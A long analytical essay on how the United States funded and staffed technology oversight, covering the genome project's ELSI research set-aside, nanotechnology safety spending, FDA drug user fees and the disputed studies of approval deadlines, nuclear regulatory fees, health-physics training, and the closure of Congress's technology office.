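The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, mapped and sequenced human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, cost about $3 billion, and produce tests for people's risk of disease, often years before any treatment. Employers and insurers might use such tests to refuse people jobs or coverage. Americans had reason to worry, since many states had once forcibly sterilised people in the name of better heredity.

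James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran the NIH side of the project at first. In October 1988, in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference, he promised to spend 3 to 5 per cent of the budget on studying such problems. Juengst (1996) writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that Watson made this decision himself. Two official planning studies had discussed the project's ethics, but nobody had suggested that the project should pay for the work. The congressional subcommittee that funded NIH was as surprised as the scientists. Juengst ran NIH's ELSI office from 1990 to 1994, so he knew the programme well but also had a stake in its reputation.

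People still disagree about Watson's motives. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats a claim by a later chair of the programme's advisers that Watson said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But people who had worked with him told Hanna (1995), a policy consultant who called the programme "a missed opportunity", that he truly believed in it. He also insisted on appointing an adviser who was sceptical of the genome project.

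The Department of Energy (DOE), the project's other main American funder, set aside 3 per cent of its genome money for social questions after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. NIH raised its own share from 3 to 5 per cent in 1991, and a 1993 law made 5 per cent the minimum.

The programme had spent almost $20 million by 1994. Its yearly budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in fiscal 2023, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that grew out of Watson's office.

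The 5 per cent applies only to NHGRI's grants to outside researchers. ELSI's funding therefore grew with one institute's budget, even as other parts of NIH and private companies took up genetics. The sums were also small compared with spending on the science. Juengst notes that by 1993 the programme had paid out about as much in total as a single genome researcher received that year.

### Grants without a route to a decision

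Most of the money went through the usual NIH grant process. A scholar proposed a project, a panel of specialists judged it, and then an advisory council reviewed it. In 2023, research and training grants that investigators proposed themselves still took 71 per cent of the money. This process is good at picking well-designed studies, but it does not ensure that anyone studies the question a legislator or doctor needs answered next year.

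A separate working group of seven experts was supposed to develop policy options. Legally, its members were temporary consultants whom the genome office's director could dismiss at will, and they had no research staff. In 1991 a congressman asked the head of NIH how a legislative proposal from the programme would reach Congress. She answered that anyone could read the programme's reports, but that a legislative proposal would go through the health department and the White House budget office. The group had never tried this route when Hanna wrote her evaluation.

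Hanna mainly objected that the programme had no authority over policy and no clear way to inform policymakers. Nearly $900,000 of the first grants went to eight white men in universities and science policy. The main products were academic books and articles, which few legislators would read.

The working group had also left patents and commercial interests off its first agenda, partly because members assumed that other staff were dealing with them. The programme was meant to anticipate trouble, but it missed the project's first political fight, a dispute over patenting fragments of DNA that contributed to Watson's resignation in 1992.

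Juengst thought critics like Hanna were judging the programme as a failed commission. He called it an "un-commission", a network of informed people who could take a problem to whichever body could act on it. His best example concerned research on families with inherited diseases.

At an ELSI conference in 1991, scientists and patients' groups pointed out that to find a disease gene, researchers had to recruit many relatives, some of whom might not want to know their own risk or let a cousin learn it. Participants at a second meeting, in 1992, found that laboratories were following contradictory practices, and asked the NIH office that interprets the rules on human subjects for guidance. That office wrote a new chapter for the handbook it sent to every ethics board in the country. An alliance of patients' groups then turned the chapter into questions for families to ask researchers. None of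 this work was on the working group's list of priorities.

The example comes from the man who ran the programme, but each step is specific enough to check, and Hanna also credits the programme with it. That success depended on an NIH office that already had the authority to interpret the rules. Scholars concerned about insurance or employment had no such office to go to.

In 1996 NIH and DOE appointed outside experts to decide how to organise the programme. The Joint NIH/DOE Committee read documents, interviewed past and present officials and advisers, and invited public comments. Its members agreed with Hanna that the working group could not make national policy from inside a DNA-sequencing project. They also reported serious concerns about the group's independence and lack of resources.

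But the committee wanted the grants to stay in the genome project, because contact with the science would keep the research realistic. It recommended a small body to review the grants, better coordination across NIH, and a separate advisory committee on genetics under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. This was close to what Juengst wanted. He had objected when Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, gave the working group more members and staff so it could act more like a commission. Juengst feared this would draw attention away from the grants and raise expectations that nobody could meet.

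### Standards for genetic testing

The programme's first large clinical effort concerned cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease. A child can have it only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene. After scientists identified the gene in 1989, laboratories could test whether healthy adults were carriers. Nobody knew how well people would understand the results, or whether carriers would suffer anxiety or discrimination.

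ELSI asked for proposals in April 1991, and eight institutions shared $1 million to begin work in 1992. Hanna thought this was too late to affect policy. In August 1992 the Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for Congress, concluded that carrier testing was quickly becoming ordinary practice. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down.

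The studies later influenced guidelines for doctors. Boyer and McEwen report in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that the results became the basis of an NIH conference in 1997. Two professional colleges, one of obstetricians and one of geneticists, then used the conference's recommendations to write their guidelines. A second set of ELSI studies led to influential recommendations on testing for inherited risk of breast, ovarian and colon cancer. Boyer and McEwen directed the programme, so they too are insiders, but the guidelines are public, and anyone can see what evidence went into them.

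Even without ELSI, medical colleges would probably have written guidelines for a test as common as the one for cystic fibrosis, but they would have known less about how patients react to the results. Hanna credits the cystic fibrosis studies with setting a precedent for other NIH institutes, which began to study the psychological effects of new tests as well as their accuracy.

The programme also influenced the genome project directly. In 1995 it became clear that most of the material for the first human sequence came from one person. The scientists were not very concerned, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars pointed out that if anyone identified the donor, the sequence could expose the health risks of the donor's whole family. NIH and DOE staff then wrote new consent rules and recruited more donors.

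### The law against genetic discrimination

The programme's supporters make their largest claim about the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The Act bars health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic tests or family medical history against them. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

Sources differ on how much ELSI contributed to the Act. NHGRI says only that research on privacy and discrimination "contributed momentum". Boyer and McEwen describe the early legal and ethical work as a foundation for the Act, and Dolan and colleagues list the Act among the policy outcomes of ELSI research. None of them traces a clause of the Act, or a legislator's vote, to a particular study.

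The history before 2008 supports the weakest of these claims. A presidential commission reported on genetic screening in 1983, and the Office of Technology Assessment published studies of genetic testing at work in 1983 and 1991. Hanna points out that insurers' trade associations had set up their own task force on genetic testing. Wisconsin passed a law against genetic discrimination in the early 1990s, when the first ELSI scholars had barely begun to publish. Members of Congress introduced federal bills from the mid-1990s on.

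Congress therefore had plenty of analysis for more than a decade before it passed the Act. Business groups opposed the bills, and House leaders did not bring them to a vote for years. When both chambers voted in 2008, only one member opposed the bill. More research would have done little to shorten this delay, much as more inspectors would not have brought about the compensation laws that Ogburn studied any sooner.

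The 2008 Act also departs from the programme's own advice, because it protects genetic information specifically. In 1993 an ELSI task force on insurance argued that the distinction between genetic and other medical information was becoming indefensible. A person with a high genetic risk of heart disease and a person with high blood pressure face the same problem when they apply for insurance. The task force wanted everyone to have basic health cover regardless of their health information. President Clinton's health reform bill included its recommendations but failed. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stopped health insurers from turning away people who were already ill, came closer than the 2008 Act to what the task force had wanted, but by then many other people had argued for the same reform.

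The programme has a better claim to credit for an earlier change in employment rules, which Juengst describes. The working group started the process in 1991 with a letter to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work and had the power to make the change. The group asked the commission to use the new Americans with Disabilities Act to protect people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The commission's final regulations adopted none of the group's recommendations. But ELSI scholars, a Senate committee and the Justice Department kept arguing for the protection, and by 1995 the commission had agreed that the law covered genetic tests of job applicants.

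It is harder to estimate what the scholars would have done without ELSI. Collingridge and others were writing about the social effects of new technology well before 1990, so Dolan and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that almost no such literature existed before the programme, apart from narrow assessments and some sociology. Some scholars would have studied genetics without the money, but many would probably have worked on other problems in medicine. Eric Lander, a leader of the genome project, joked that the project was more likely to distort research in bioethics than research in molecular biology. If he was right, one drawback of the programme was that these scholars did less research on other subjects.

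### Did dependence soften the criticism?

Collingridge's worry about money and expertise applies to ELSI, because the genome project funded its own critics. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public-interest group, refused to apply for grants so that it could stay independent. Other critics suspected that the programme would turn scholars into publicists for genetics.

Juengst accepted part of this criticism. The programme assumed that genome research was worth doing, so it would not pay anyone to ask whether the project deserved its money. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, published a list of research priorities and pointed out that the list did not rate the question of whether the project should go ahead. This did not surprise them, because they thought the project was the wrong funder for an independent answer.

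On other questions, Juengst argued, grantees were about as free as publicly funded researchers can be. They chose their own subjects, outside specialists judged their proposals, and NIH did not control their conclusions. One geneticist called ELSI the only federal science programme he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst named several grantees who had criticised the project, including a sociologist who studied how its leaders set priorities and another who critiqued the metaphors they used to promote it.

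Juengst also suggested testing the charge by looking for systematic differences of opinion between scholars with grants and scholars without them. This would be a fair test, but he did not carry it out. His list of critical grantees shows that criticism was possible, but it does not show how much criticism the money discouraged. A review of the grants in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses. The form of the grants may explain this better than their source does, because a standard NIH application suits a survey of patients better than a book of philosophy.

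The working group was much easier to control than the grantees. In early 1996 Collins vetoed its plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned in protest and accused NIH of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, a sociologist who took over temporarily, asked why the split between science and social questions should be 95 to 5 rather than 50 to 50.

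The remaining members resigned after the joint committee's report, and the group had stopped its policy work by 1997. The panels that followed mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to silence the group or to move its policy work to better-placed bodies. Either way, the set-aside had protected the group's funding but not its authority, since even Duster's 50 per cent would have left the director with the same veto.

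### Nanotechnology without a fixed share

Other governments copied the set-aside. In 2001 the Dutch government reserved 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics programme for ethical and social research, and Norway's later biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes allotted 2 to 5 per cent. The United States took a looser approach to nanotechnology, the making and use of materials on a scale of billionths of a metre. Particles that small can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, and may reach parts of the lungs and body that larger ones do not.

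The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 gave a legal basis to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research by many federal agencies. The act required research on ethical, legal and environmental concerns, public discussion of them, and an outside review by the National Research Council every three years. It did not set a minimum share of the research budget for any of this.

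In 2005 the agencies reported spending about $35 million on environmental, health and safety research, or roughly 3 per cent of the nanotechnology initiative's budget. By 2010 they reported about $90 million, nearly 5 per cent, and the share rose above 5 per cent over the next few years. Nanotechnology had no fixed percentage but reached about the same share as genetics.

The early totals were too high, however. GAO examined the 119 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2006 and found that 22 of them, with about 18 per cent of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of the 22 were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. A fixed share would have made this problem worse, since an agency short of its quota has a reason to relabel its projects.

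The National Research Council was more concerned with the direction of safety research than with total spending. In its December 2008 review of the federal safety strategy, it found that the document was not really a strategy because it had no clear goals, no plan for reaching them and no way to measure progress. The agencies had mostly listed research already under way. In 2012 the Council advised them to keep core spending at about $120 million a year and add a modest amount for shared tools, data and test materials.

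In its 2012 report, the Council also questioned whether the initiative should both promote nanotechnology and manage research into its risks. The Council wanted separate authority and budgets for the two jobs, much as Congress had separated them for nuclear power in 1974.

Some of the safety research produced usable standards. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, recommended a limit on workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes after studies found that the fibres damaged animals' lungs. But the institute can only recommend limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which can make them binding, has not adopted this one.

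### Scholars and decisions

ELSI's clearest product is a field of scholars who have written thousands of articles and books. The programme has also paid for university centres and for training younger researchers. Few governance programmes have had such steady funding for so long. NHGRI (2026) proposed renewing its calls for ELSI research with only minor changes.

A legal minimum does not guarantee that the money arrives on time. Congress kept NIH's 2026 budget close to its earlier level, but through early July the agency was committing funds 42 days behind its average pace for 2021 to 2024, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). A former head of grants at NHGRI said that officials elsewhere in the government had stopped awards she had signed. The figures cover all of NIH, but ELSI's grants go through the same system.

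The scholars had most influence on national policy when another body passed their findings to someone with power. The health department followed the joint committee's advice and set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, and later a broader one on genetics and society. The second committee used ELSI research in a report on gene patents. According to Dolan and colleagues, that report became part of the evidence in the case in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene.

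These committees had no set-aside, and the second closed in 2011 while the grants continued. They also could not make decisions. In 2000 the first committee recommended that the Food and Drug Administration review new genetic tests before laboratories sold them. The agency did not issue a final rule covering tests that laboratories develop themselves until 2024, and a federal court struck it down in 2025.

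## Can an industry pay for its own oversight without weakening it?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost its case over genetic tests, but companies still need its approval to sell a new drug in the United States. Drug companies pay for most of the reviews. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were also paid through fees from the owners whose boats they examined, and many of their inspections were worthless. Drug fees have a much better record, though they have changed how the agency works.

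### The bargain of 1992

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies then had to submit far more evidence, but the FDA's staff did not grow to match. By 1992 a review took more than 29 months on average, and 70 per cent of new medicines won approval abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). People with AIDS had protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to treatment. Companies were losing sales while their patents ran down, so a fee for faster reviews was cheap for them. But they feared that Congress would use the fees to replace tax funding.

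The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 dealt with both concerns. A company pays a fee when it applies for approval (about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for an application with clinical data) and a yearly fee for each product on the market (about $442,000). In return, the FDA promised to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline for a standard drug was originally 12 months and fell to 10 after 1997. "Priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatment, have a six-month deadline.

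A consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* said the fee a drug company pays the FDA "does not buy yes." The company pays the same amount if the FDA refuses the drug, and a refusal also meets the FDA's deadline.

The FDA's fees must add to public money. If Congress cuts the agency's own appropriation below a floor set in the law, the agency loses the right to collect fees. This rule protects companies from paying twice, but it also required the FDA to keep up its spending on drug reviews in lean years, so the agency took staff and money from work that had no fees.

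| | Before or early in the programme | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval | More than 29 months on average (1992) | Median of 12 months for standard drugs, 8 for priority drugs (2026) |
| Staff of the FDA's drug centre | 1,041 (1981) | 2,395 (2005), more than 5,000 (2024) |
| Fees as a share of the FDA's whole budget | None (before 1993) | Nearly half (2024) |

The last row includes fees on medical devices, generic drugs and tobacco. Within the human drugs programme, fees cover about two-thirds of the cost.

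Reviews were already getting faster before PDUFA, so the Chamber, a business lobby, goes too far in calling the faster reviews a direct result of the law. GAO reported in 1995 that the average time fell from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. Fees did pay for many more reviewers, and the FDA probably could not have kept up its pace without them. Taxes could have paid for the same reviewers, but Congress had not provided the money.

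### What patients gained

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used sales figures to estimate what the faster reviews were worth to patients and companies by making each drug available sooner. They estimated that companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. They calculated that these gains were equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

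To estimate the harm, they included every drug that companies had submitted in PDUFA's first ten years and that was later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that PDUFA was to blame for all of these withdrawals and that the drugs had helped nobody. Even then, the estimated loss was about 56,000 years of life, well below the lowest estimate of the gain.

The estimated gain is less certain than it looks because it is based on sales, not on a count of patients who lived longer. Sales measure what people and their insurers will pay, and they will pay for a drug whose dangers they don't know about. The estimate of harm also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Still, the gap between 56,000 and 140,000 is wide enough to allow for considerable error, and faster access probably did more good than harm. Even so, the way a programme sets deadlines can cause avoidable harm.

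### Deadlines that shape judgement

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it had approved at other times. The FDA's head of drug evaluation replied that deadlines were only "guidelines", and a spokesman said that managers were allowed to miss them, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

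The agency also found errors in the data. Clark Nardinelli, the historian of child labour, had become an FDA economist and was one of the study's critics. In July, Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent.

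Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missed warnings could change the comparison a lot. If the near-deadline drugs had done as well as the rest, about nine fewer drugs would have had a severe problem over 13 years.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. It used data on 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, the chance that a drug not yet approved would be approved that month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12, then moved to month 10 when the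 deadline did. Neither peak existed before PDUFA, which is strong evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of approvals.

The evidence about safety is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviews suffer most in their last stage, when officials settle the label and the plans for managing a drug's risks. A missed deadline is visible at once and puts fee income at risk, whereas a poor decision may take years to show. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the finding, arguing that the 2012 data had clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious influences on safety. Nardinelli and one of his co-authors were FDA economists.

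 With cleaned data and more controls, the effect was neither robust nor statistically significant.

FDA officials also studied more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not predict later warnings or withdrawals, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who belonged to neither side of the dispute, found the opposite, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017).

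| Study | Drugs | Result for approvals near a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, as corrected in 2008 | 314, from 1993–2005 | 15% had a severe safety problem, against 5% of others |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, from 1993–2007 | Odds of a new black-box warning 3.3 times as high, and of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times |
| Schick and colleagues | The 2012 data, cleaned | No significant effect |
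| FDA officials, in RAPS | Over 200, submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010 | No effect found, with 11 withdrawals and 30 black-box warnings |
| Downing and colleagues, in Brennan | 222, from 2001–2010 | Significantly more safety events of all kinds |

The FDA officials had only 11 withdrawals to study, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Downing's team had 123 safety events, but 59 of them were safety notices, which are often less serious than a withdrawal. The pattern could also appear even if deadlines don't make reviews less careful, because reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and still be working on the difficult ones when the deadline approaches. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that in Downing's study, drugs with reviews of under 200 days had fewer safety problems, which fits this explanation. But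 Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before PDUFA, which is evidence against it. A modest effect of the deadlines on safety seems more likely than none, but its size is very uncertain.

Abolishing the deadlines would not end the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA issues 15 per cent of its approvals in December, almost twice what an even spread across the year would produce. The figure is 21 per cent in their sample from Europe and East Asia. No regulator they knew of had a formal year-end target, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. They think officials like to finish pending work before the calendar year ends. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of serious harm, even after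 the researchers controlled for the disease and the type of review.

A better design lets reviewers take longer when they have a reason. The 2012 renewal of PDUFA did this by starting the clock on drugs with new active ingredients two months after submission. Today's median approval times of 12 and 8 months exactly match the time these deadlines now allow, so the typical drug is still approved close to its deadline. All the samples in the table end before this change, so they can't show whether the extra time helped. The latest renewal proposal would let the FDA extend a deadline once while a company fixes problems at its factory, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval.

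### Dependence on the payer

The FDA's right to collect drug fees expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry. Congress then passes a law to put the agreement into effect. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) notes that everyone involved treats the renewal as must-pass legislation because the agency needs the money. The current law expires on 30 September 2027.

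The FDA and industry held 127 negotiating sessions for this renewal, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. FDA minutes show them agreeing the wording of the commitments almost line by line. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings. The seventh was a half-hour online call in May to confirm that the talks with industry were over (FDA, 2026).

The FDA published the proposed agreement in August 2026 and took public comments until 16 October. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) describes the agreement as the first in thirty years to shrink, with a lower cost and less hiring.

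The companies have used their position to change the terms. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that first test a drug in people overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that by April the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for testing in the United States. That dispute was about trade policy more than safety. Limits on how the FDA could spend the fees mattered more to patients. For the first ten years, it could use them to review drugs but not to monitor approved drugs for harm, which companies had less reason to want. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002. The painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 Congress provided more fee money for safety monitoring and gave the FDA new powers to order studies and label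 changes.

Critics also worry that fees influence approvals. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that successive fee laws have made relations between the agency and industry more cooperative. That may be true, but the fee can't explain this decision on its own, since the FDA would have kept the money even if it had rejected the drug. Patients' groups had also pressed hard for approval.

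Industry funding weakens oversight more when firms can choose their inspector. In Europe, medical device makers choose and pay private certifiers. One of these certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Drug companies in the United States also pay their regulator, the FDA, but they can't turn to another American regulator if they dislike its decision.

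The FDA has several safeguards against dependence on industry, including a fee that companies owe whether or not their product is approved and a minimum level of public funding. It lacks a process that keeps the companies paying the fees out of decisions about how the agency works. Congress could set the fees by law and settle the review goals separately, with patients' groups participating fully in the talks.

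### Paying by the hour

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets a larger share of its funding from industry than the FDA does, but it does not negotiate its budget with the companies. Since 1990, Congress has required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from licensees. Congress decides each year what the agency may spend, and the NRC then sets fees to recover that money for the Treasury, so charging companies more doesn't give the agency more to spend.

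Plant owners pay a yearly fee of around $5 million for each operating reactor. Anyone who wants a specific service, such as the review of a new reactor design, pays for the regulator's staff time by the hour. In 2025 the full rate was a little over $300.

Hourly charges are fair in that a difficult application costs more than a simple one, but they are hard on new designs. When a company proposes a reactor with an unfamiliar coolant or fuel, the NRC's reviewers have to learn about it first, and the applicant pays for that time. The next company with a similar design benefits from what the reviewers learned without paying for it. A start-up also pays years before it sells any electricity, and cannot know the final bill when it applies. By contrast, a drug company pays a flat fee however long the FDA's reviewers take.

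Congress has moved some of these costs to taxpayers. A 2019 law removed the cost of preparing rules for advanced reactors from the fees. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate to roughly $150 for companies applying to build such reactors, and authorised prizes that would repay the fees of some of the first successful applicants.

The lower rate reduces the bill for a 100,000-hour review from more than $30 million to about $15 million. That helps, but an applicant's own work can cost far more. NuScale, the first company to win NRC approval for a small modular reactor design, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its application.

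An executive order of May 2025 went further and directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, with caps on hourly fees to enforce the deadline. This would create the problem of deadlines in nuclear regulation too. If a hard question came up late in a review, the NRC would have to answer it quickly or finish the review at its own expense.

### Income that falls when the industry shrinks

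A shrinking industry pays less in fees, but its regulator's work may not shrink with it. The number of operating American reactors fell from 104 in 2012 to 92 in 2022. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still needed rules, researchers and an emergency centre, so each remaining reactor had to bear a larger share of the cost. Owners pressed for a smaller agency, and its staff fell from about 4,000 in 2010 to under 3,000. Some of the cuts were reasonable, since the NRC had hired people to review new reactors, many of which never went ahead. In 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee per reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. The cap protects owners, but if more reactors close, either taxpayers will have to make up the lost fees or the NRC will have to spend less.

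The drug fees handle this risk better than those of Britain's embryo regulator, whose income varies with the number of treatments. The law sets the total the FDA should collect and adjusts it for inflation and workload. The agency then sets each fee based on how many payers it expects. About four-fifths of the money comes from yearly product fees and the rest from applications, so a poor year for new drugs has little effect on the FDA's income. The FDA also keeps a reserve. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, it used money left over from earlier fees to continue reviews, though it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

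None of this would help for long if Congress failed to renew the law. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) warned that the White House or Congress might use the bill as a bargaining chip. A larger share of tax funding would reduce both that danger and the FDA's dependence on drug companies. Without it, a long enough delay in renewal after September 2027 would force the agency to lay off reviewers, even if companies were still willing to pay for them.

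## Where did the expert staff come from, and did governments keep them?

A regulator that lays off its reviewers cannot quickly replace them when the money returns, because the work takes years to learn. With a new technology, there may be no trained people to hire. The United States solved this problem early for nuclear energy by training people for a new profession, radiation protection. It was less successful at keeping the expertise it had. Congress closed its technology office in 1995, the regulator of offshore drilling fell behind the companies it inspected, and the FAA came to rely on aircraft makers' engineers to check their employers' designs.

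### Training the first health physicists

Before the Second World War, few people worked even half-time on protecting others from radiation. In 1942 the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, put eight specialists at the University of Chicago into a separate unit and named their field "health physics", as Kathren and Tarr recount in *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (1974). Health physicists monitor radiation and keep people's doses within permitted limits. The project soon needed more of them for its plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and began formal training at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944. By about 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission counted roughly 375 professional health physicists, including some who worked outside its own plants and laboratories.

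The AEC then moved the teaching into universities. From 1950 its fellows took a year of courses at Vanderbilt University or the University of Rochester, followed by three months at a national laboratory. According to Physics Today's *Radiological physics*, a fellow received free tuition and $1,500 a year, or up to $2,500 if he had a wife and children. Eighteen universities eventually taught the course.

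The scheme trained 910 fellows for about $6.1 million, or roughly $6,700 each, before it ended in 1973, according to *ORAU* (Pollard, Andrews and colleagues, 1980), a history of the university consortium that ran it. The total was less than 3 per cent of what the AEC spent on developing civilian reactors in 1969 alone.

Most of the fellows stayed in the field. A survey in 1971 got replies from 823 of the 882 former fellows it contacted. Of these, 162 were still studying, and the rest had jobs:

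| Employer in 1971 | Former fellows | Share working in health physics |
|---|---|---|
| Government, including the AEC | 266 | 93% |
| University teaching | 162 | 90% |
| Industry | 150 | 77% |
| Military | 30 | 53% |
| Other | 53 | 32% |

About 85 per cent of fellows passed the profession's certification process, compared with about 52 per cent of candidates whose graduate training someone else had paid for. This is weak evidence that the AEC's courses were better, because the AEC may have picked stronger students. The evidence that the AEC drew new people into the field is more convincing, since several former fellows said they had not known what health physics was before the fellowship (ORAU 2006).

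At a conference in 1955, the graduates voted 180 to 15 to form the Health Physics Society, which had nearly 3,000 members by 1966. Almost everyone on its first permanent board worked for the AEC or its contractors. By 1974 university staff outnumbered them, so the profession had become less dependent on the AEC, which had created it.

The AEC had reason to pay for this training because it could not run a plutonium plant without people to monitor workers' exposure. Officials who wanted more production therefore also wanted more health physicists. They were less keen on reactor reviewers, because a careful reviewer could delay a plant.

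The AEC's shortage of reviewers in the late 1960s probably did not come from a national shortage of nuclear engineers. With the AEC's help, a sister programme trained 1,380 fellows in nuclear science and engineering for about $13 million. When the consortium surveyed them in 1971, 385 worked in industry and 276 in government, of whom only 21 listed the AEC itself as their employer.

A third fellowship programme trained industrial hygienists, whom the AEC wanted to control toxic metals such as beryllium. The AEC planned for only eight new fellows a year, but at times it could not find enough qualified applicants, partly because the Public Health Service was offering many more traineeships. The programme ended in 1963 after training 80 people.

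### Congress closes its technology office

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it lacked technical advisers of its own. In the debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts from the executive agencies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its reports described a technology's likely effects and the options for Congress, without recommending any of those options.

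*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives the office's budget as $2 million in 1974 and $21.3 million in 1995. Adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1992. For its last decade the office could have no more than 143 employees, but contractors brought the reported total to about 200 in the early 1990s. It produced about 750 reports, papers and other documents in just over two decades.

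In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut government spending, including spending on Congress. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), conceded that the office had "done a good job". He argued that the General Accounting Office, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies could do the same work.

Later events count against him. Congress briefly turned to the National Academies more often, then went back to its earlier level. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002, seven years after OTA closed, and had completed only 16 by 2019. Comparing that number with OTA's 750 is unfair because OTA's total includes many short papers. The other bodies also did a different kind of work. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the National Academies usually tell Congress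 what to do, whereas many members want the options laid out so they can decide for themselves.

Critics had a better case when they said OTA was too slow. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Congress sometimes voted before the report came out, which left it of little use to legislators. The delay was partly due to careful outside review, and OTA staff also gave briefings and testimony while a study was under way.

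The charge of political bias probably did the most damage. In the 1980s OTA doubted that President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan, though it also praised the agency's quality controls in general. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's creation until 1995, so many Republicans saw OTA as a Democratic agency despite its balanced board.

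Some members of Congress tried to save part of the office by cutting its budget from $22 million to $15 million, eliminating 50 of its 190 jobs and moving the other 140 to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the attempt failed.

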